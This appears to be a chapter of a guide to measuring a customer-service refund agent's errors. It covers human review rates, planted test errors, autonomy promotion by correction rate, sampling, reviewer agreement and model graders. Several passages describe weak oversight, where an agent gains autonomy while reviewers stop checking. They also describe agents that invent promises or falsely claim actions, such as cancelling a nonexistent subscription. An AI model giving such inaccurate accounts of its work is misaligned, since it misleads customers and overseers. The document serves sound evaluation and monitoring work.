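Software teams keep unusually good records of corrections. A programmer or an agent submits a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can comment on, reject or merge into the product. If a merged change causes trouble, somebody can undo it with another pull request, called a revert.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared human review rates for pull requests with and without traceable AI use in 224 organizations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use throughout the period. The rate for those with AI use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell,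 which suggests that the remaining reviews were less thorough.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company more closely. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

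| Measure | Early period | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the same period. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but the change looks larger when counted as rejections, because the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Some of the most recent pull requests may still have been open when the data ended.

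A flat revert rate is weak evidence of stable quality. People revert a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. If the share of faulty changes doubled while the fraction of them that people noticed and reverted halved, the revert rate would stay the same. Written reviews fell by nearly half at this company. Reviews happen before the merge and reverts after it, so the comparison is inexact, but a team that reads less of its code may also take longer to find what broke.

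The study counted pull requests that were themselves reverts, so its revert share doesn't measure how often AI-written changes were later reverted. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times, so the share of reverts fell. Bug fixes per developer rose more than either, to 2.6 times. Without issue-tracker data, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones.

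They also looked for quick repairs. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature there. That comparison would miss a fault that surfaced after a month or that a colleague fixed. The researchers conclude that the data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out harm to quality, because short-term measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. This seems right. For the retailer, a flat two-week reversal rate would similarly be evidence against a surge of obvious underpayments but wouldn't rule out overpayments or wrong accounts.

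Automated review may not catch the errors that people miss. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite research in which reviewers with AI help found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. The number of corrections could therefore rise even if reviewers catch no more severe errors. The retailer should report overrides of severe errors separately.

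### Planting known errors

The retailer has to measure *d* to get from the override rate to the error rate. It can insert proposals it knows are wrong into the approval queue and count how many staff catch. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest such a test for banks in a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. The bank would periodically inject proposals that are materially incorrect but benign, and intercept them before they take effect. It would also track how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals. If the logs show that people approve reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as working without step-by-step approval, even if the software settings require it.

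Subtracting *f* from both sides of the formula gives *o* − *f* = *e*(*d* − *f*), and therefore:

e = (o − f) / (d − f)

If staff catch 20% of the planted errors in the new version's queue and 60% in the old version's, the new version's error rate is (1.76% − 1%)/(20% − 1%) = 4% and the old version's is (2.18% − 1%)/(60% − 1%) = 2%.

The formula also needs *f*, which the retailer can estimate by having a second person check each overridden case, about 18 a week for the new version, and count those in which the agent was right. The retailer can then calculate the error rate from the confirmed overrides alone. The second person confirms 8 overrides in 1,000 cases, and staff catch 20% of errors, so there were about 8/0.20 = 40 errors. Leaving out the mistaken overrides cuts the standard error of the estimate from about 2.2 points to 1.4, before allowing for uncertainty in *d*. That uncertainty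 is considerable with only 100 planted errors. The true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28% when the measured rate is 20%, which puts the error rate between 2.9% and 6.7%.

Planted errors therefore give only a rough error rate, but they are good for detecting when staff have started checking much less. If the retailer plants only 20 errors in each version's queue, it should expect staff to catch about 12 from the old version and four from the new one. That gap is almost three standard errors, large enough for the retailer to see within a week that the two override rates aren't comparable.

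The estimate depends on how realistic the planted mistakes are. If they were so obvious that staff caught 40% of them but only 20% of the real ones, the retailer would estimate an error rate of 8/0.40 = 20 in 1,000, or 2%, and the new version would look as good as the old one. The best planted mistakes are copies of real mistakes by the same version, with the same kind of summary attached.

The retailer can do this without harming customers or staff:

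- It copies a closed case and changes one detail, so no live customer is waiting for the answer.
- It gives the copy an identifier that the payments and messaging services refuse, so that approving it cannot send money or a reply. It tests this block before planting anything.
- It tells staff beforehand that the queue contains test cases, and reveals each one as soon as they have decided.
- It reports catch rates for teams only. Young argues for measuring groups and never individuals, because personal scores would turn the measurement into surveillance and corrupt the data.
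- It labels the plants and keeps them out of the override rate and out of any data used to train the agent.

The number of planted errors needs a limit, because too many could change how carefully staff check. Adding 20 to a week's 1,000 cases raises the share of wrong proposals from 4% to about 6%. Adding 100 raises it to about 13%, and staff who see that many mistakes may become more watchful than usual. The retailer would then be measuring a level of attention that doesn't last after the test.

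The retailer can run the refund check on every proposal and count how many of the wrong ones staff overrode, so it doesn't need to plant errors that the check can detect. Planted errors are most useful for mistakes that no record contradicts, such as a false rule in a reply. Blind review of finished cases is another way to count those mistakes.

### Promoting an agent on its correction rate

Corrections can also be used to decide how much autonomy an agent gets. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. At first the agent only observes. It then produces drafts in isolation, and a person reviews all of them. At the next level, its drafts take effect once a person approves them. At the top level, it acts alone and people intervene only in exceptional cases.

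The system divides an agent's outputs into windows of *N* consecutive outputs and calculates the correction rate for each, which is the number of outputs that needed a human correction divided by *N*. After the initial stages, the agent moves up a level only if all of these conditions hold:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is at or below a fixed threshold.
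- Enough outputs pass an automated quality score, if the team has a validated one.
- A person explicitly authorizes the promotion.

Demotion needs no authorization. The system automatically lowers the agent's level if the correction rate exceeds a second threshold or the agent's inputs differ too much from earlier ones.

The human authorization and the automatic demotion are sensible safeguards because they make autonomy harder to gain than to lose. But if the retailer set the promotion threshold at 2%, the old version would fail at 2.18% and the new version would pass at 1.76%. If the new version had replaced the old one between the two windows, the drop would also count as improvement, and a manager who saw it would have little reason to withhold authorization. Once the agent acted alone, staff would look at fewer cases and make fewer corrections, so the demotion threshold would become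 harder to reach.

An agent can also meet the improvement condition by chance. If its correction rate stays at 2% and each window has 100 outputs, the later window will have fewer corrections than the earlier one about 40% of the time. An agent with no corrections in either window fails the condition because the number of corrections did not fall.

The main weakness of the correction rate, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that a low rate may mean either that the agent is competent or only that its reviewer no longer looks closely. They say that teams must monitor reviewers' engagement, and they recommend periodic seeded checks, which are planted errors. However, their promotion formula contains no term for engagement, so an agent can meet every condition while nobody is checking its work. Their proof of concept doesn't show how much this matters, because it used a language model's scores,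 taken before any human review, on 40 to 60 prompts per condition. It didn't test whether using the correction rate leads teams to promote the right agents.

The retailer could fix the gate by dividing the correction rate by the share of planted errors that staff catch. The result is an upper estimate of the error rate because it treats every override as justified. It is 2.18%/0.60, or 3.6%, for the old version and 1.76%/0.20, or 8.8%, for the new version, which now ranks worse. To pass a 4% threshold, the new version would have to make fewer errors and staff would have to catch a larger share of them. If staff still caught only 20%, even a version that made no errors would score 1%/0.20, or 5%, because of mistaken overrides.

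## Reviewing a sample of cases by hand

Some of the agent's mistakes, such as telling a customer a false returns rule, do not appear in the payments ledger, so somebody has to read finished cases to count them. Reading all 20,000 cases a week would take too long, so the retailer estimates each version's error rates by reading a sample of its cases.

### How teams evaluate agents now

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or a pilot. Only 31 of the 86 answered the question about evaluation methods. Of those 31, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share relying on people could easily be anywhere from 57% to 86%.

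Pan and colleagues' 74% also includes validation of an agent's output by operators and end users, as well as by experts, so it doesn't show how many teams review a random sample of finished cases. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers). Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. Experts reviewed the cases in which the judge had low confidence, along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

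Later surveys found similar results. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, based on 1,340 responses from late 2025, reports that 59.8% use human review and 53.3% use model judges. Among respondents with agents in production, 71.5% record full traces, but only 44.8% evaluate live work and 22.8% do no evaluation. LangChain sells tools for tracing and evaluation, and 63% of its respondents work in technology. In a 2026 survey by the investor Amplify, presented at a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), 56% of respondents said they monitored quality or task success in production.

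Much of the human checking is informal. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap*. Fifteen consulted domain experts, and 12 began with "vibe checks", or unstructured trials of the product. Only three could explain fairly clearly what they did in a vibe check. The paper defends the practice as a necessary first step, and one participant had turned his reactions into written criteria. The retailer could write its first rubric that way, but it needs a fixed procedure to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one.

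### The procedure

1. Draw cases from the canary and the control over the same days and by the same rule. Save each case's chance of selection.
2. Remove the version number, the model's name and any detector flags. Shuffle all the cases into one queue and assign them to reviewers at random.
3. Show the order, the warehouse scan, the ledger entry and the returns policy beside the conversation.
4. Ask each reviewer to score the case alone against a short rubric, with a one-line reason for every failure.
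5. Give a random quarter of the cases to a second reviewer who can't see the first score.
6. Send disagreements to a third person who knows the policy well. Keep the two original scores beside the final one.

Hiding the version prevents reviewers from being more lenient with the one they expect to be better. They may still recognize the new version by its style, so the retailer should ask them to guess which version handled some of the cases. If they are right much more than half the time, they can often tell the versions apart.

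Reviewers need the records because a confident closing message can mislead them, as it misled Advani's model graders. *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, gave its annotators the reference solution and let them check ambiguous cases in the environment where the agent had worked. The retailer may have to build its own review screen, because the platforms that record agent traces offer no structured way to label them (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, *Annotrace*, 2026).

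The rubric can fit on that screen:

```
1. Was the refund, refusal or hand-off correct?    yes / no / can't tell
2. Was every statement about the policy true?      yes / no / can't tell
3. Was every statement about the case true?        yes / no / can't tell
4. If not, how serious was the worst mistake?      minor / moderate / severe
5. Is anything else wrong?                         free text
```

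hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for practitioners, also recommends pass/fail answers over ratings from 1 to 5. The written reasons help with a problem that gave van der Maden and colleagues their title: teams often collected scores but couldn't act on them, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused a failure.

The rubric has no question about which step caused the failure, because people often disagree about that. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students practiced on 100 runs before looking for the root cause of failed agent runs. Pairs of students still chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. The retailer's reviewers have easier questions, but they also need practice. *ClawTrack* (2026) held a calibration session on five practice turns, which it excluded from its results.

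### How much the reviewer matters

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by a deployed voice-and-video agent. Reviewers scored the recordings in 14 batches over five months. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

One reviewer scored every batch, and a stricter one joined in May. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. The agent's adjusted score rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August, but the stricter scoring kept the raw average almost flat. Within the same batch, the second reviewer was also 2.2 percentage points less likely to flag a critical failure. That gap is slightly larger than the 2-point difference between the retailer's two versions, so the procedure assigns cases to reviewers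 at random.

The two reviewers mostly agreed on events, such as whether the video froze, and disagreed on matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer on every batch, so a team can estimate each reviewer's severity and correct for it. The correction assumes that severity stays constant, but in their data the gap between the reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, so it works better for a trend over months than for a single batch.

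### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two of the retailer's reviewers score the same 200 cases.

| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First reviewer: correct | 4 | 186 | 190 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

They agree on 190 cases, or 95%. But most cases are correct, so two people who marked cases "wrong" at random, equally often, would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*:

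κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The first reviewer marks 5% of cases wrong and the second marks 4%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.914. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.914)/(1 − 0.914), or 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The reviewers agree on only four of the 14 cases that either one marks wrong.

Low agreement makes it harder to see a real difference between the versions. Reviewers who each caught 70% of the wrong cases and marked 1.5% of the correct ones as wrong would produce a table much like this one. They would report an error rate of about 4.2% for the new version and 2.9% for the old one, so the gap would shrink from 2 points to less than 1.4. The retailer would then need about two and a half times as many cases to detect it.

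Kappa is imprecise when failures are rare. With 200 cases, a measured value of 0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Reading the ten disputed cases will usually help more than calculating kappa to more decimal places. The retailer may find that one reviewer fails a correct refund if the reply contains a false remark, while the other passes it. It can then clarify the rubric and rescore the earlier cases from both versions. If reviewers still disagree on a question, engineers can learn from the answers, but the retailer shouldn't base a release decision on them.

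Published kappas for agent traces are higher, but reviewers in some studies had help from a language model. *CodeTracer* had a random 15% of its runs labeled twice and reported a kappa of 0.73 for identifying the step that caused the failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.94, but a language model had drafted the labels before the two annotators finalized them. If both started from the same draft, some of their agreement may have come from the model. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls this risk anchoring and measures how often the final human label matches the model's suggestion. The retailer can avoid the problem by hiding any model score until the reviewer has answered.

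### How many cases to review

Suppose the retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 4%. It also accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference between two versions that are equally good. Statisticians call these 80% power and the 5% significance level. The number of cases it needs from each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

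Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. The result is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384)/0.0004, or about 1,140 cases per version. The canary would take eight days to produce that many. Reading the 2,280 cases from both versions at ten minutes each would take 380 hours. The retailer could finish collecting cases within a week by reviewing all 1,000 from the canary and about 1,550 from the control, but those would take longer to read.

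Few teams would do that for every release. With 200 cases from each version, the retailer would expect to find eight errors in the new version and four in the old one, and would have only about a one-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. Samples that size have 80% power only if the new version gets about 8% of cases wrong.

Severe failures are even harder to measure because they make up only 0.4% of the new version's cases. The chance that a random sample of 200 contains none is 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 45%. For the old version, with a rate of 0.2%, the chance is 67%. A sample without severe failures is therefore weak evidence that the new version is as safe as the old one. The retailer would have to read about 750 of the new version's cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one severe failure. Comparing the two severe rates with 80% power would take about 11,700 cases from each version,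 or almost 12 weeks of canary traffic.

Since the refund check already covers every case, reviewers' time is better spent on mistakes it can't detect and on cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Reviewing more of the suspect cases

Stratified sampling means dividing cases into groups, called strata, and sampling each group at its own rate. The retailer might put flagged traces and large refunds in one stratum and everything else in another. To estimate the overall error rate, it would weight each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a case with a one-in-ten chance would count as ten cases.

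Suppose 200 of the canary's 1,000 cases have a flagged trace or a large refund. The retailer reviews 120 of these and 80 of the other 800.

| Stratum | Cases | Reviewed | Chance of selection | Weight | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged trace or large refund | 200 | 120 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 18 | 30 |
| All others | 800 | 80 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | – | – | 19 | 40 |

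The weighted estimate is 40 wrong cases in 1,000, or 4%. The raw rate in the sample is 19 in 200, or 9.5%, because the retailer chose cases that were likely to be wrong. If it compared that raw rate with the rate in a random sample from the control, the new version would appear to make almost five times as many errors as the old one, when it makes twice as many.

Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. The single error among the 80 routine cases counts as ten, so the estimate would have been 3% if reviewers had found none there and 5% if they had found two. The standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.2 for a simple random sample of 200. The larger benefit is that reviewers find 19 errors to study instead of about eight.

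Every case needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for a group that reviewers never see. If the retailer reviewed only suspect cases, it would miss the ten errors among the routine ones. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) makes a similar point about moderation. Of the hate speech Meta removed, its systems had found over 97% before anyone reported it, but that figure leaves out what both the systems and users missed. Meta therefore treats prevalence, the share of viewed content that breaks its rules, as the more important measure.

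### Keeping a purely random part

The retailer should also draw some cases at random from all of each version's traffic, perhaps 50 a week per version, because any rule for choosing suspect cases reflects the failures the team already knows about. In a controlled audit on arithmetic and chemistry tasks, *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that detectors' outputs could be correct under their own rules yet give an incomplete or misleading description of the run.

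A random sample of 50 cases has a 92% chance of including at least one with a new fault that affects 5% of cases, but only a 39% chance if the fault affects 1%. The sample needs no weights, so the retailer can still compare one week with the next after changing its detectors.

Reviewers also have to be free to report problems the rubric leaves out. The company Zhang and Esposito studied scored recordings on nine groups of technical questions and also collected an overall impression from 1 to 10. On a test channel, the average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 while the nine technical scores barely changed. The fault never reached production. Almost all of these scores came from one reviewer, so there was little independent confirmation of what that person saw. On the live agent, impressions showed no clear trend while the technical score improved. An overall impression is therefore more useful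 as a reason to investigate than as a release metric. The retailer's fifth question takes a text answer instead of a number for the same reason.

### Time, expertise and privacy

If each week the retailer reviews 200 stratified and 50 random cases from each version, and a second reviewer reads a quarter of them, the total is about 625 readings. At ten minutes each, that takes 104 hours, the work of nearly three full-time reviewers.

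Ten minutes is an assumption, and longer traces take much more time. *TRAIL* (2025) reports that labeling every step of one research or coding trace took 30 to 40 minutes, or 110 to 120 minutes including verification by others. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that this full process costs $38 per trace at $20 an hour. The company in Zhang and Esposito's study paid its reviewers $7,806 a month. If six months of that pay covered all 3,521 live and test recordings, each review cost about $13.

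Review also takes calendar time. In that company, about half the scores in a batch arrived more than a week after the interview. At that pace, a one-week canary would end before reviewers had scored most of its cases. The retailer should reserve reviewers' hours and set a deadline for their scores before the canary starts.

Reviewers need to know the work well enough to recognize a plausible mistake. *AlphaEval* (2026) observes that domain experts define the quality criteria for agents in production, and *ClawTrack* chose annotators with at least three years of professional experience in their field. The retailer's experienced refund staff are the obvious choice, but nobody should review a case they approved. When two reviewers disagree, the person who maintains the returns policy can decide. Meta also relies on a third person when two reviewers disagree in its *precision metric*, which measures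 how often its moderation decisions are right.

Privacy limits what reviewers can see. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said their agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data, though fewer than 30 people answered that question. The retailer can hide names, addresses and card numbers and have a program show only whether the refund went to the original card. Reviewers should still see details that affect a case's difficulty, such as the order value and the number of items. Zhang and Esposito couldn't check whether the mix of interviews had changed along with the scores, because their recordings had no identifiers for the candidate or the job.

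Reviewers may not be allowed to read some cases at all. Meta's *prevalence metric* excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, so it doesn't measure how common violations are there. If the retailer isn't allowed to read cases from one country, it should say that its estimate excludes them and compare the two versions only on cases from the other countries. It can still run the automated refund check on the excluded cases if the law allows, but it won't know how often the agent told those customers a false rule.

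## Scoring cases with a model

The retailer's reviewers can read about 250 of the canary's 1,000 cases a week. A model grader could read all 1,000 within hours. But when the agent gets only 4% of cases wrong, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the agent's.

### What the grader receives and returns

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, defines the basic form as ŷ = J(x, C). The model J receives an item x and criteria C, and returns a verdict ŷ. For the retailer, the item is a finished case and the criteria are a short rubric:

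```
Material
    returns policy
    all messages, tool calls and tool results
    warehouse scan, order record and ledger entry

Questions (answer yes, no or can't tell, and copy the line that decides it)
    1. Does every statement about the policy match the policy text?
    2. Does every statement about the order match the order record?
    3. Did the agent carry out everything it promised?
```

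The rubric omits the amount because the refund check already compares it with the warehouse scan. A "no" flags the case as wrong, and a "can't tell" sends it to a person. Having the model give the deciding line lets a program confirm that the line exists and a reviewer check the answer in seconds. The retailer should hide the version number from the model, as it does from human reviewers.

### Scoring one case or comparing two

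A grader can score each case alone, or it can compare how two versions handled the same case and choose the better one. The retailer needs single-case scores to estimate an error rate, because a comparison doesn't show whether either version was right. If both versions invent a returns rule, the grader may still prefer one of them. The retailer would also have to replay each return with the other version on a copy of its order system. Comparisons are useful for judging tone and clarity.

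When a model compares two answers, its verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen nearly always gave the same verdicts when rerun, so repetition alone would not have exposed the problem. A common remedy is to present each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes.

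### Scoring the final reply or the whole trace

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk much like the retailer's. A script handled cases correctly, and Mohammadi created 300 faulty runs by changing one step in a correct run each time, for example by skipping the eligibility check or adding an invented promise to the reply, so every run had an exact label without human review. The same 14-billion-parameter model graded these runs and 100 correct ones in two ways.

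| What the grader received and had to do | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Share of flags that are right if 5% of runs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and final reply; judge the reply | 61% | 33% | 9% |
| Every step; check each one | 86% | 0% | 55–100% |

The reply-only grader's 61% overstates its performance. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply identical. The grader flagged 34–76% of those faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the correct runs they came from just as often, so it detected none of these faults. Mohammadi recommends comparing each run that has a planted fault with its correct original, because a grader can flag many faulty runs without detecting the faults.

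The range for the step-by-step grader is wide (55–100%) because there were few correct runs. Even with no false alarms in 100 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

Even with every step available, the grader flagged only nine of the 50 invented promises. It caught one sentence, an apology offering a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. It passed a reply that claimed the agent had canceled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the run. The retailer's third question covers such promises directly, but Mohammadi didn't test a separate check of this kind, so the retailer would have to measure whether it works.

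Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. When the same model ran the refund desk, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-by-step grader flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. Thirteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but the gap is a good reason to test a grader on the agent's own mistakes.

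The trace may not be enough either, because a payment tool can report success when no money has moved. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives its grader the trace, the changes to the database and the conditions for completing the task. Long traces are also harder to score. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, later steps can depend on earlier ones across hundreds of steps. The retailer's cases average about eight steps, so trace length should matter less.

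### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

A grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of right cases it passes. Suppose the retailer's grader flags 60% of wrong cases and 5% of right ones. Its sensitivity is then 60% and its specificity is 95%.

| Per 1,000 cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong and flagged | 12 | 24 |
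| Right but flagged | 49 | 48 |
| Total flagged | 61 | 72 |
| Reported error rate | 6.1% | 7.2% |

The error rate has doubled, but the reported rate has risen by less than a fifth because most flags are false alarms, and their number hardly changes between versions.

Percentage agreement with people would not reveal this weakness. The retailer's grader agrees with the correct label on 93.6% of the new version's cases, but a grader that passed every case would agree on 96%. Cohen's kappa is 0.40 for the retailer's grader and 0 for the one that passes every case.

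If the retailer knows the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *c*, it can work backwards from the observed rate *r* to the true error rate *e*. The formula for override rates also works here, with the grader in place of the staff:

r = e·s + (1 − e)(1 − c)

Solving for *e* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

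e = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the new version, this is (0.072 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.022/0.55, or 4%. For the old version, it is 0.011/0.55, or 2%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction in 10,000 simulations at each of 21 accuracy levels. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time with the correction, but almost never without it, except at a few accuracy levels.

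### How much uncertainty remains

The correction removes the bias but increases the random error. The observed rate of 7.2% has a standard error of √(0.072 × 0.928/1,000), or 0.82 points. Dividing by 0.55 raises it to 1.49 points, so the 95% interval is 4% plus or minus about 3 points. The canary's result would therefore be compatible with the old version's 2%, even though the grader had scored all 1,000 cases and the retailer knew the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Error-free human labels on about 175 random cases would give an equally precise estimate.

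The retailer can also grade the control's 19,000 cases, which measures the old version's rate to within about 0.6 points. But the canary still limits the comparison, because it would need about four and a half weeks of traffic for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Suppose the retailer measures them on 200 separate human-labeled cases, eight wrong and 192 right. Under the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, the interval widens to plus or minus 6.6 points. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most cases are right. If the true specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the same 72 flags would imply an error rate of 2.2% instead of 4%.

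The 200 human labels alone would give an interval of plus or minus 2.7 points, so the retailer would do better to ignore the grader when estimating the rate. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected grader is more precise than the human labels alone, assuming it can score unlimited cases. At a 4% error rate, a grader that is equally accurate on wrong and right cases would need at least 96.6% accuracy to improve on the human labels. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, was accurate enough to do so. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

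### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a different way to combine many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels. The retailer would apply it to the canary as follows:

1. The grader scores all 1,000 cases.
2. People label 250 of them, drawn at random. They find 10 wrong cases, of which the grader flagged six, and 240 right cases, of which it flagged 12.
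3. The retailer compares the two rates in this sample. The grader flagged 18 of 250 cases, or 7.2%, while people found 4% wrong, so the grader's rate is 3.2 points too high.
4. The retailer subtracts this difference from the grader's rate on the other 750 cases. The grader flagged 54 of those, or 7.2%, so the corrected estimate is 7.2% − 3.2%, or 4%.
5. The retailer calculates the interval from the noise in both parts.

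If a flag or a "wrong" label counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the 95% interval is:

4% ± 1.96 × √(0.063/250 + 0.067/750) = 4% ± 3.6 points

Here 0.063 is the variance of the difference between the grade and the human label, and 0.067 is the variance of the grade. The interval is valid for large samples however poor the grader is, because people measure the grader's average error on a random sample of the same traffic. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently confirmed that the method's intervals have their stated coverage.

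But a valid interval can still be wide. The 250 human labels alone would give an interval of plus or minus 2.4 points, because their variance is only 0.038. Per 1,000 cases, the grader makes 64 mistakes (48 false alarms and 16 misses), while the agent makes 40. When failures are rare, the plain method can narrow the interval only if more than about half of the grader's flags are right, and here only a third are.

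The retailer can reduce this problem by multiplying the grader's rates on the labeled sample and on the other cases by a single weight between 0 and 1. The best weight here is about 0.24, which narrows the interval from 2.4 points to 2.3. The 750 grades then narrow the interval as much as nearly 40 extra human labels would. A grader that caught 86% of wrong cases and falsely flagged 1% of right ones would, with its own best weight, narrow the interval to 1.7 points, about as much as doubling the number of human labels would.

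The labels have to come from the new version. On the old version, the grader's rate is 6.1% and the true rate is 2%, a difference of 4.1 points. If the retailer subtracted that difference from the grader's 7.2% on the new version, it would report 3.1% instead of 4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 4%, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. In simulations, Lee and colleagues confirmed that this correction stayed unbiased when the share of right answers differed between the labeled and unlabeled cases, but the estimator used in prediction-powered inference became biased.

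### Biases that can favor one version

Both corrections become unreliable if the retailer reuses old measurements and the grader treats the new version's writing differently, possibly because of its length or formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers that should have tied. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In other pairs, the content was the same, but one answer used markdown, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference.

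| Grader | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

People might also find formatted answers easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for every model except GPT-4o.

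Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 models, and only 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly preferred longer answers in Soumik's test. The results may disagree because Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers that differed in many ways, while Soumik held the content nearly constant. Soumik's test is closer to a canary in which the new version makes the same decisions but writes longer replies. But both studies compared pairs of answers, so length could affect single-case scores differently.

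The evidence about confident wording is less direct. Advani's graders treated confident closing messages as signs of success, and Mohammadi's grader passed most of the invented promises, but neither study changed only the tone of a reply.

A grader may also favor models from its own family. This is hard to measure because a model that gives its own answers high scores may have written better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with independent judgments of their quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated the bias with a statistical model and found that GPT and Claude graders gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that found same-family preference even when graders followed a rubric.

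If the retailer's new version uses a model from a different provider, a Claude grader might score a Claude-based canary more leniently than a GPT-based control. Choosing a grader from a third family avoids the most obvious conflict, but the retailer still has to check the grader's verdicts on both versions.

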